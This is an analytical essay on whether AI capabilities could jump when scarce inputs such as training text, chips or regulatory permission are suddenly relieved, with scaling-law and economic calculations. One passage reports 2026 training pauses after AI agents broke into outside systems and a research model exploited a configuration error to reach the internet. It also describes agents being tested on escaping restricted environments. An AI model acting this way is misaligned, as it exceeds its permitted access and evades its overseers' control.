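The percentage gain in output from a 1 percent improvement in a, divided by the gain from a 1 percent improvement in b, is ((a·x)/(b·z))^ρ. Suppose a and b are both 1, x is 1 and z is 100. If ρ is −1, improving the use of the scarce input raises output 100 times as much as an equal improvement in the use of the plentiful one. Under Cobb-Douglas, the two improvements raise output equally. If ρ is ½, which makes the inputs substitutes, improving the use of the plentiful input raises output ten times as much.

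There is little evidence so far that scarcity steers AI research in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Anson Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as a larger supply of data. If that is right, researchers were easing a shortage of text before it arrived, but scarcity probably didn't prompt the work, because text was still plentiful for most of the years Ho and colleagues studied.

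China offers a rough test, because its developers have had far less access to advanced chips than American ones and should have worked harder to save them. Second Thoughts considers the popular account of this effort exaggerated, since American laboratories have also been cutting the cost of a given level of capability, by about tenfold a year. This doesn't refute the theory, because American developers have been short of chips too, but it suggests that greater scarcity did not visibly speed up invention.

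A strong incentive to find a way to use less text also does not guarantee that one exists or that anyone will find it soon. If researchers learn to use less text in many small steps, the shortage eases gradually and capabilities don't jump. But if they search for years and then discover one method that works, the shortage eases suddenly, as the argument for jumps requires.

### How trade moved idle chips to Anthropic

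One firm may have spare inputs while another is short of them, and the two can trade. In May 2026 Anthropic rented an entire data centre from a competitor. Amodei said that the company had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but in the first quarter both had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) describes the result as a severe compute deficit, with usage limits that frustrated customers.

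Meanwhile xAI, the AI developer founded by Elon Musk and bought by SpaceX in February 2026, had more chips than it could use well. The Information reported that xAI's servers were less busy than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this cost SpaceX billions of dollars. Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Within a month, the deal gave Anthropic more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, about a sixth of OpenAI's megawatts at the end of 2025. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled one of the main limits on its coding tool for most paying subscribers.

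Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total over three years. Anthropic's prospectus values the since-expanded deal at up to $120.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, expected in December 2026.

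Accounts differ on why the chips were available. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quotes SpaceX describing the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity". But *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had no surplus and could not make the site work for its own model, Grok. Colossus 1 held several generations of Nvidia chips on an ageing network, and SpaceX had communication delays when it tried to link the site to two campuses more than 10 miles away. Second Thoughts adds that key staff kept leaving xAI.

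The two explanations are compatible because chips can be slack for training frontier models and still be useful for running finished ones. Colossus 1 lacked the good networking needed for frontier training, and perhaps also people who could work around its faults. Running a finished model is less demanding. The Information notes that this work is more predictable, which makes it easier to use chips efficiently. The sale therefore moved the chips to work that suited them better.

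Colossus 1 is good evidence that one firm's slack doesn't last long when another firm is short of the same resource, but it doesn't show that trade can remove slack across a whole industry. If every developer ran out of useful text at about the same time, they would all have spare chips for training and none would want to rent more for that purpose. An overhang large enough to advance the frontier would probably be shared across developers like this, because when one developer lacks an idea or a kind of data, the others usually lack it too.

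### Inputs that money cannot quickly buy

To keep inputs in balance, developers must also be able to buy more of whichever one is scarce. This isn't always possible. Paying for more attempts at a discovery doesn't guarantee one, and the supply of web text from before chatbots became common is fixed.

New human writing is too slow to make up the difference. If a developer hired 10,000 people who each wrote 1,300 tokens (roughly 1,000 words) a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 3.25 billion tokens a year. At that pace, they would need more than four centuries to write the 1.4 trillion tokens on which DeepMind trained Chinchilla. They could still fill small, valuable gaps, such as worked solutions in a specialised field.

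A developer that cannot obtain more of a scarce input can still avoid slack by buying less of everything else. If chips were useful only for training, developers would order fewer of them once training text ran out. But developers also buy chips to serve customers, so the total can keep growing even if the number used for training does not. Every chip might then be worth its cost, and the company would consider its inputs balanced. It would still have a reserve of chips that it could move from serving customers to training if more text became available, though this would disappoint customers. That reserve was small for Anthropic in early 2026. It would be larger for a developer that devoted most of its compute to customers.

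### Long lead times and the size of the slack

Even when developers can buy the scarce input, it may take years to arrive. Building a chip factory takes years, connecting a large data centre to the power grid can take as long, and a doctorate in machine learning takes about five years. Developers therefore have to guess in advance what they will need.

Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and its forecast for 2026 was far too low. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 14-fold while its spending on compute grew only 3.8-fold. The company can cover part of such a shortfall with short-term rentals, which usually cost more per unit. A wrong forecast still takes time to create a large imbalance. If usage grows 80-fold a year and capacity was planned to grow tenfold, usage is 1.7 times the planned level after one quarter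 and eight times after a full year.

The same calculation gives the size of any slack that delays create. Suppose two inputs start in balance, and then one grows by a factor of g each year while the other stays fixed. After T years, the growing input is g^T times as large as the amount the other can use. If the scarce input also grows, by a factor of h each year, the slack is a factor of (g/h)^T.

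Other inputs usually grow alongside AI chips, which slows the build-up of slack. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, but research staff have also been growing, about 2.4-fold a year by the figure Tadepalli uses, so chips per researcher grow only about 1.4-fold a year. If all the other inputs stayed fixed, two years of chip growth at the recent rate would leave 11 times as many chips as those inputs could use.

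| Yearly growth of the plentiful input relative to the scarce one | Slack after 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (chips against research staff) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 2-fold | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3.3-fold (chips against a fixed input) | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 | 36 |

These ratios are an upper limit on what relief could do to output under constant returns to scale.

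Because developers order chips in advance, some slack forms even if a developer notices a shortage of another input at once. Suppose the supply of useful text stops growing today. The developer cancels all later chip orders but has to take those due in the next 12 to 18 months. If these arrive at the usual pace, it will have 3.3 to 6 times as many chips as the text supports by the time the cancellations take effect.

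Anthropic has committed itself for much longer than that. According to Tom's Hardware, it owes Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Estimates of the whole programme range from the figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) to roughly $800 billion, which Tom's Hardware reached by adding up minimum payments, maximum payments and its own estimates. A company with such a contract saves nothing by leaving chips unused, so it will keep them running even on work of little value. If text, power or ideas became the binding constraint in 2028, these contracts could sustain an imbalance for years. Anthropic could try to sublet the chips, but only if some other developer didn't have the same shortage.

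### Inputs made for another purpose

The balancing argument applies to people who buy inputs for AI, but not to inputs that other people paid for. Before ChatGPT, demand for video games determined how many graphics chips factories made, and people wrote web pages to inform, sell to or argue with one another. Nobody involved lost anything because AI developers had not yet found a use for the chips or the text. The surplus could therefore grow to any size without any AI laboratory making a bad purchase.

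A very large overhang can probably form most easily when an input has built up for other uses. That is becoming less likely for hardware because AI is now a main reason for making chips. Second Thoughts cites one analyst's forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's output of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. If so, diverting all the remaining DRAM from phones, laptops and other products in 2027 would raise the supply for AI by only 45 percent, and a developer who suddenly needed ten times as much memory would have to wait for new factories.

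AI developers don't budget for some other stocks of data and have little control over their size. Hospitals, factories and government offices, for example, keep large records for their own reasons. It is uncertain whether these records would help to train better models, but nobody has limited them to match the number of chips.

### Mistaken beliefs about the best mix

A developer balances its inputs by comparing what it believes the next dollar spent on each will achieve. If those beliefs are wrong, it can follow this method faithfully and still waste a lot. DeepMind, for example, made Gopher too large for the amount of text it was trained on because it trusted a published rule for balancing the two.

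The leading developers were all following much the same advice, so neither trade nor imitation could correct that mistake, and someone had to test the rule. One might expect large errors to be short-lived because finding one brings a large reward, and this one lasted about two years. But finding it took more than 400 training runs, which few organisations could have afforded.

Secrecy could make such errors less common but slower to disappear. According to Second Thoughts, leading American laboratories now rarely publish their advances. They are therefore less likely to copy one another's mistakes, and a laboratory that corrects a mistake has no reason to tell the rest. Capabilities may then jump at individual companies at different times, which would look smoother in a measure of the whole field.

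### Permission to proceed

Export controls can prevent a developer from keeping its inputs in balance even when it has the money to do so. The United States limits sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Second Thoughts says that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do excellent work but can't train frontier models because they lack chips. Money doesn't solve the problem, except by buying smuggled chips, which Second Thoughts says have filled many Chinese data centres.

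Ending the chip controls would quickly help Chinese developers, who already have the engineers and methods. The effect on the world's best models would be smaller. Second Thoughts puts Chinese laboratories about eight months behind, so their first eight months' worth of gains would only let them catch up. The additional chips would also come from the same factories that supply everyone else, leaving fewer for American developers until production grew.

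In 2026, two leading developers paused some of their training after their AI agents broke into outside systems. OpenAI went first, stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after that. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

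OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models restarted on 1 October. All three pauses were over by late October.

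Public accounts don't settle whether the chips from the paused runs sat idle or went to serving customers, but there was plenty of other work for them. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing, and its customer products stayed available. OpenAI has also said that its new monitoring needs a meaningful amount of compute. In September it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes several flaws they found. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available, so it would lose money by leaving usable chips switched off. Most of the chips probably did something useful, though some may have sat idle for days while engineers decided what to do with them.

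The pauses were too short to create an overhang. At 3.3-fold growth a year, computing capacity grows by 4 percent in 11 days and by 5 percent in two weeks. A year-long pause could create one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that developers should start building tools to coordinate such pacing across companies and countries. If a coordinated pause stopped large training runs for a year but let developers keep serving customers, they would still have a reason to buy chips, and capacity might grow 3.3-fold. If research on small models also continued, algorithms would improve during the pause.

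Permission can return faster than the other scarce inputs. A government or a company can lift a restriction for every training run in a single day, whereas a factory takes years to build and a discovery may never come. A long pause followed by a sudden restart would therefore fit the argument for jumps unusually well. Much of the resulting gain would make up for progress lost during the pause, and a gradual restart that limited how much larger each new run could be would spread the gain out.

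### Estimates of σ that take balance for granted

The balancing argument complicates the evidence on complementarity, because economists who infer σ from what firms buy have to assume that the firms have already adjusted their purchases to prices. Whitfill and Wu explicitly assume that each laboratory picks the cheapest combination of research compute and staff for the amount of research it wants to do.

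A shortage can make σ look lower than it is. Suppose the true σ is 2 and wages double relative to the price of compute. A laboratory should then use four times as much compute per employee. If suppliers can deliver only enough to double it, an economist who estimates σ from prices and purchases will get 1. Long contracts can cause the opposite error. If a laboratory ordered many chips before prices changed and they arrive afterwards, the economist may mistake an old plan for a strong response to the new prices.

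Whitfill and Wu measure the price of compute by the rental rate of the chips each laboratory was probably using. That is the right price if a laboratory can rent as many chips as it wants at that rate. When customers are queuing for capacity, another chip is worth more to the laboratory than the listed rent, and the equation should use that higher value, called the shadow price.

The argument for jumps needs both a σ below 1 and a large imbalance between inputs. Estimates based on spending support a σ below 1 only if there was no large imbalance in the years they cover. They therefore can't be used as proof of strong complementarity in an argument that also claims slack was building up in the same laboratories over the same years. The scaling-law estimates of about 0.74 for model size and text avoid this problem, because researchers set the inputs themselves and measured the result. No one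 has yet run such an experiment for researchers and compute, so the estimates for those inputs are least reliable for years of severe shortage, when an overhang might be forming.

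## How far output rises before another input binds

If a shortage leaves other inputs idle, the scarcest of them limits how far output can jump when the shortage ends. For example, a developer might need text, chips, researchers and electricity in fixed proportions, and have enough of each to permit outputs of 1, 3, 8 and 20 respectively. Text binds, so output is 1. The table shows how output changes if the developer then obtains ten times as much of one input after another.

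| Change | Text | Chips | Researchers | Electricity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 1 |
| Text ×10 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 20 | 3 |
| Chips ×10 | 10 | 30 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Researchers ×10 | 10 | 30 | 80 | 20 | 10 |

Increasing text tenfold raises output only threefold, because chips then become the binding constraint. More text would not raise output further, so the next gain has to come from chips. By the last row of the table, text is the binding constraint again, so three tenfold increases have raised output tenfold in total.

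The size of a jump also depends partly on earlier improvements that had no visible effect when they happened. If the developer had bought the chips first, output would have stayed at 1. The new text would then have raised it from 1 to 8 at once.

The result is similar if the inputs can partly substitute for one another. With ρ = −1 and no weights, the four limits combine as 1/Y = 1/1 + 1/3 + 1/8 + 1/20. Ten times the text raises output 2.5-fold, and unlimited text raises it just under threefold.

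### Why many inputs close to binding make large jumps unlikely

Output can jump tenfold only if the supply of every other input is at least ten times what present output needs. Suppose each of these supplies is independently between 1 and 100 times what is needed, with an even chance of being more than ten times.

| Number of other inputs | Chance that a tenfold jump is possible | Median limit on the jump |
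|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | ×10 |
| 3 | 12.5% | ×2.6 |
| 5 | 3% | ×1.8 |
| 10 | 0.1% | ×1.4 |

The spread is invented and assumes that equal ratios are equally likely. The estimated jump also depends on how finely one divides the inputs. "Compute", for example, includes processors, memory, networking and electricity, and a shortage of any of them can stop the rest from being useful. An estimate based on only three or four inputs will tend to overstate the possible jump.

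The assumption of independence matters even more. If one input has been missing for years while developers kept the others balanced with each other, the others will all have slack at once, and their number hardly matters. A large jump is most plausible in that situation and least plausible when developers have been adjusting all the inputs to one another, since many will then be close to binding.

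### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why AI systems that help with AI research may produce a "growth spurt" rather than a lasting acceleration.

1. Training depends on two necessary algorithms with efficiencies A₁ and A₂. Their compute costs add up, so overall efficiency A is given by 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.
2. AI helps to improve only the second algorithm, and the first stays as it is.
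3. A better second algorithm raises overall efficiency, which makes models more capable, and more capable models improve the second algorithm faster.
4. As the second algorithm improves, it uses a smaller share of the compute, so each further improvement does less for overall efficiency.

For example, let the first algorithm use 10 units of compute and the second 90, and let AI repeatedly halve the second.

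| Halvings | Second algorithm's compute | Total compute | Second algorithm's share | Overall gain from the latest halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100 | 90% | |
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 82% | ×1.82 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 69% | ×1.69 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 53% | ×1.53 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 36% | ×1.36 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 22% | ×1.22 |

The total can never fall below 10 units, so the most AI can achieve is a tenfold gain.

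The share column also shows how much of each small improvement gets through. If the second algorithm's share is s, a 1 percent rise in A₂ raises A by s percent. Overall progress keeps accelerating only if

φ + m·s − (1 − s) > 1.

Here φ describes how past progress on the second algorithm affects further progress on it, and m measures how strongly overall efficiency feeds back, through capability, into research. The term (1 − s) is the rate at which the share shrinks. With φ = 0.5 and m = 1, the condition holds as long as s is above 75 percent. The acceleration in the example therefore ends between the first and second halvings, although the second algorithm still uses most of the compute.

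Progress on the second algorithm alone accelerates for longer, until s falls to 50 percent, because that requires only φ + m·s > 1. A laboratory could therefore see AI improving one part of its software faster and faster while overall efficiency growth was already slowing. The spurt then ends, but another may follow if AI also begins to speed up work on the first algorithm.

Cunningham and colleagues' second cause is that some algorithms can improve only so much. Their example is kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. If kernels are 50 percent efficient now, their efficiency can at most double, however good AI becomes at writing them. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so.

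Where AI helps most is an empirical question. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in work where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, than in designing new model architectures, where a proper test takes many. They also point out that efficiency could improve faster without broad abilities doing the same. AI might become better than people at optimising algorithms while still lacking suitable data to improve at less well-defined work.

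### Amdahl's law

The same arithmetic applied to computer design in the 1960s, when some designers expected large gains from having many processors work on a problem together. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, pointed out that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary programs were housekeeping, such as moving data around. These instructions seemed to need to run one after another, so extra processors could not speed them up. He thought a machine built for one purpose might halve the housekeeping but could hardly cut it to a third. From those figures, he estimated a maximum speed-up of five to seven times.

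His paper contained no equations, but people now write Amdahl's law as

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k),

where p is the share of running time that an improvement affects and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If k grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). With housekeeping at 20 percent of the original time, p is 0.8 and the limit is five. In the growth-spurt example p is 0.9, which gives the tenfold limit.

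Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. He also explained why bottlenecks last: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." This suggests that a constraint that has been binding for years will be hard to relieve. The next one may be easier, since nobody had much reason to work on it while another input was limiting output. In the first example, output that jumps to 3 might therefore soon rise further.

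Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same. In a comment printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel wrote that larger problems can reduce the sequential part and the coordination overhead to almost nothing. With a thousand processors, engineers may simulate the weather in finer detail instead of running the same simulation faster. Similarly, if an input became abundant, AI developers could choose projects that use more of it, and they would then gain more than a calculation based on their old projects implies.

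### Weak links in a whole economy

Jones illustrates weak links with the desktop computer, which has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s but does not make its user 100 million times more productive. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the published version of his essay also gives an illustration in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent.

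How far output rises depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If inputs that make up a share s of total cost become unlimited and the others stay fixed, output under a CES production function rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

| Share of inputs that become unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of the US economy) | ×1.005 | ×1.02 | ×1.08 |
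| 50% | ×1.19 | ×2 | ×16 |
| 90% | ×1.8 | ×10 | ×10,000 |

The middle column is the limit in Amdahl's law. The formula gives Jones's 19 percent gain when σ is 0.2, but the same change would double output at 0.5 and raise it sixteenfold at 0.8. The value of σ makes little practical difference for a small share such as software's, but for a large share it determines whether output rises modestly or enormously.

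Most of the gain comes from the last inputs to become unlimited. At σ = 0.5, making the first 90 percent of inputs unlimited raises output tenfold, and the next 9 percent raises it tenfold again. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches just 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until about 2060.

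Critics mostly dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts earlier automation and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating most tasks could bring a very large one-off rise in output, even without a lasting increase in the growth rate. If that rise happened within a few years, growth could count as explosive during that period. Weak links are therefore a good reason to expect a small jump in output when one input becomes abundant, but a weaker reason to expect a small jump when nearly all inputs do.

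The table also assumes that nobody changes jobs. If AI takes over half the tasks and the people who did them move to the other half, output at σ = 0.5 rises fourfold instead of twofold, because each remaining task gets twice as many people. Moving freed inputs to the tasks that still limit output can therefore matter as much as relieving the original constraint.

### How fast idle chips can move to a new use

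The fourth premise of the argument for jumps is that developers can redirect idle inputs immediately. A single company can do this quickly, as OpenAI did when it shifted research compute to coding by AI. But most of the world's AI chips are outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) were in operation at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes a three-month delay between sale and use, and a six-month delay would reduce it to about 12 million.

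| Developer | Estimated compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million H100-equivalents |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together | roughly 15% of the world total |

The first three probably had 20 to 30 percent of the world total. All five therefore had about 35 to 45 percent, though Epoch AI warns that these figures are more tentative than its usual data. Smaller developers, services that run openly available models, and systems that recommend videos and advertisements probably used much of the rest.

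If the five laboratories took over every other AI chip in the world, their compute would rise 2.2- to 2.9-fold. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so this would equal only seven to nine months of its growth. OpenAI alone, with 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute, could in principle grow seven- to tenfold, but only by taking its rivals' chips as well.

Contracts make even the smaller increase hard to get quickly. Cloud companies have promised much of the remaining capacity to customers for years ahead, so a laboratory has to buy those customers out or wait. Once the owner agrees, the transfer can take as little as a month, as with Colossus 1. Installing new chips doesn't have to take much longer if a building is ready. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. If no building is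 ready, constructing a new data centre takes years.

The chips also have to suit the new work. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange results, and the faster ones usually wait for the slowest. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that a mixture of chip types was a key reason for renting out the site. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and software tuned for Nvidia chips has to be reworked to run well on them. Distance between sites is another obstacle, as SpaceX found when it tried to link its campuses.

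These limits matter much less for running finished models, since each copy needs only a small group of chips. If a discovery made it worthwhile to run millions of AI researchers, developers could therefore use scattered and mismatched hardware. They could not use such hardware for a training run ten times as large, at least not soon, even if a discovery made one worthwhile.

Other uses also compete for the chips. Anthropic used its new capacity mainly to relax limits on customers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*, customers on the lowest API tier for its Opus models could now send 500,000 tokens a minute instead of 30,000. Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 30 percent rise in time spent on Instagram videos, so it would give up valuable business if it moved the chips running them to training. While companies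 can move idle chips as fast as contracts allow, they will move chips already in use only if the new use is worth more than the old one.

This outside reserve is also shrinking. Epoch AI gives the example of two laboratories that together hold 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the total, and if a discovery required many more chips, the laboratories would have to wait for factories to make them.

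### More supply or a better method

A method that needs less of the scarce input can relieve a shortage faster than new supply can. Suppose chips are scarce, developers have 100 of them, and factories will add 200 evenly over the next year. If the factories doubled their output today, developers would have 14 percent more chips than planned after one month and 67 percent more after a year, because the change would affect only new chips. A method that halved the number of chips needed for the same result would have the same effect as doubling the total supply as soon as developers adopted it, because it would also apply to the chips they already have. Such a method also costs almost nothing to copy.

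The effect on capability may take longer. A better training method doesn't improve finished models, so its benefits appear with the next training run, perhaps months later. A better way of running models, however, can improve existing services within days.

Some methods save one input by using more of another. Using models to write training text, for instance, saves human writing but uses more compute. In the first example, suppose a method needs only a tenth of the text but twice as many chips per unit of output. Text would then permit an output of 10, but chips would permit only 1.5, so output would rise by half instead of tripling.

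A method may also need more compute than anyone has before its full benefit appears. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T by

C = min(A, T) · T.

With A at 4 and T at 10, capability is 40. If automated research suddenly raised A tenfold to 40, capability would rise only to 100, because compute, T, would then bind. If T later tripled to 30, capability would rise ninefold to 900. The breakthrough would cause a modest jump, followed by unusually fast progress while developers added chips.

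New supply is usually easier to see coming than a new method. Outsiders can watch a data centre being built for a year or more, but a laboratory can adopt a method without telling anyone, and its rivals may learn of it only when the next model comes out. A sudden jump is therefore more likely to come from a method than from new supply, provided that the method saves a lot of compute at once. Such a method would be unusual, since most of the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the compute needed by less than half.

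## A shortage of training data followed by a new source of data

Suppose the supply of useful text stops growing fast enough, a point called the "data wall", while developers keep adding chips. For a few years the extra chips do little for training, because models have already learned most of what the available text can teach them. Then someone finds a way to produce good training data with models, known as synthetic data, and developers can use the spare chips both to generate it and to train on it. This version of the argument for jumps is unusual because the surplus input, compute, could itself produce the scarce one, data.

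*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that compute for pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) is growing fourfold a year, while web text is growing 3 percent a year. Model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so four times the compute calls for only twice the text. At those rates, a developer with just enough text today would need about seven times the text available in three years.

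### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecasts when training sets will use up the public text that people have written. In the first version, they predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026, according to Fortune (2024). For their 2024 revision, they estimated how much text is in Google's index. They assumed about 250 billion web pages, about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and roughly four bytes per token. After allowing for uncertainty in these figures, their median estimate was 510 trillion tokens.

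Much of this text is unsuitable for training. Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of it once they have removed duplicates. They then multiply the total by up to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, for which Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

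The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that year that, on this trend, the largest training sets would equal the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. The date would be about a year earlier if developers trained models on 2.2 times the amount of text that makes the best use of training compute, in order to save on running costs. The estimate was still on Epoch AI's website in May 2026. At the same growth rate, the largest training sets would reach 80 to 90 trillion tokens by late 2026, near the low end of the estimated stock. Outsiders can't check this because several leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets.

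A one-off addition to the stock of training data delays the shortage only briefly. If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays the shortage by less than ten months. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens that search engines can't reach. Using all of these tokens would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would violate users' privacy, and no single company has access to them all.

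### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage is to go through the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much this helps. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an equally large model that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes helped less and less. Their formula for the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text is

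D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the amount of different text, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is about 15. However many passes a developer makes, D′ can't exceed 16 times U. They also found that computer code could make up half of the training data without harming performance on language tasks. Doubling the data with code and then using it four times would, on their estimate, be about as good as having eight times as much text.

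Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that more passes over the same data can do harm because the model starts to memorise its training text, and that this overfitting is worse for large models. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula implies that more passes never do harm. Lovelace and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the Chinchilla law, which in its simplest form is proportional to R · N/U, where N is the number of parameters. To test the change, they trained the model that each law recommended for a dataset of 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, while a fuller version of the new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The second model predicted text better, with a perplexity (e to the power of the loss)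 of 17.7 against 19.3.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) identifies a point at which additional compute stops helping. With 500 million tokens of unique text, its fitted law gives the lowest loss for a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the text. Beyond that, either a larger model or more passes would make the predictions worse. By the 6ND rule, this best run uses about 43 times as much compute as a well-balanced single pass over the same text. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers would go from that single pass to the best run in 2.7 years.

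Muennighoff and colleagues reached their lowest loss much later. With 100 million tokens, it took about 7,000 times the compute of a balanced single pass, which would correspond to more than six years of growth. The two groups used different text and training methods, and both worked with small models. In either case, repeating text would keep additional chips useful for years after the supply of text stopped growing, although each added chip would help less than the last.

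### Ten times the compute, then ten times the text

The Chinchilla law shows how much a new source of text would help after a short period of scarcity. The table starts with the Chinchilla model and uses the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. In the second row, compute has grown tenfold with no new text, so the developer uses all the extra compute to train a larger model. In the last two rows, ten times as much text has become available.

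| Training run | Compute | Parameters | Tokens read | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| More compute, same text, one pass | 10 | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.929 |
| More compute, same text, 3.2 passes | 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.922 |
| More compute, new text | 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 |
| Larger model reads all the new text | 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 |

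The new text lowers the loss from 1.929 to 1.921 without any more chips. A 1.5-fold increase in compute would have the same effect, and would take three and a half months at the recent rate of growth. The developer can't make good use of all the new text, because training on it also takes compute. Training the 700-billion-parameter model on all 14 trillion tokens would require another tenfold increase in compute, so the loss would fall further, to 1.886, only as fast as the developer added chips.

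The third row uses Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text and gives a loss within 0.001 of the loss with new text. This estimate is probably too low, because the formula leaves out overfitting. If repetition raised the loss by 0.5 percent, as it did for their 8.7-billion-parameter model, the loss would be 1.931, and the developer would get a slightly lower loss by training on the text only once.

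New data adds more after a longer shortage. After a hundredfold rise in compute, the same new text would be worth a fivefold increase in compute instead of a 1.5-fold one. A large jump therefore requires a shortage that lasts several years without developers finding a good way around it.

### Getting more from scarce text

Developers who have plenty of chips can look for training methods that help models learn more from each token. Kim and colleagues studied this by limiting themselves to 200 million tokens but using as much compute as they wanted. Adding parameters and passes over the data soon led to overfitting. They corrected this by increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and makes memorising harder. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models separately and averaged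 their predictions, which is called ensembling.

| Method | Loss with unlimited compute | Text saved |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 3.75 | |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3-fold |
| Stronger weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.2-fold |

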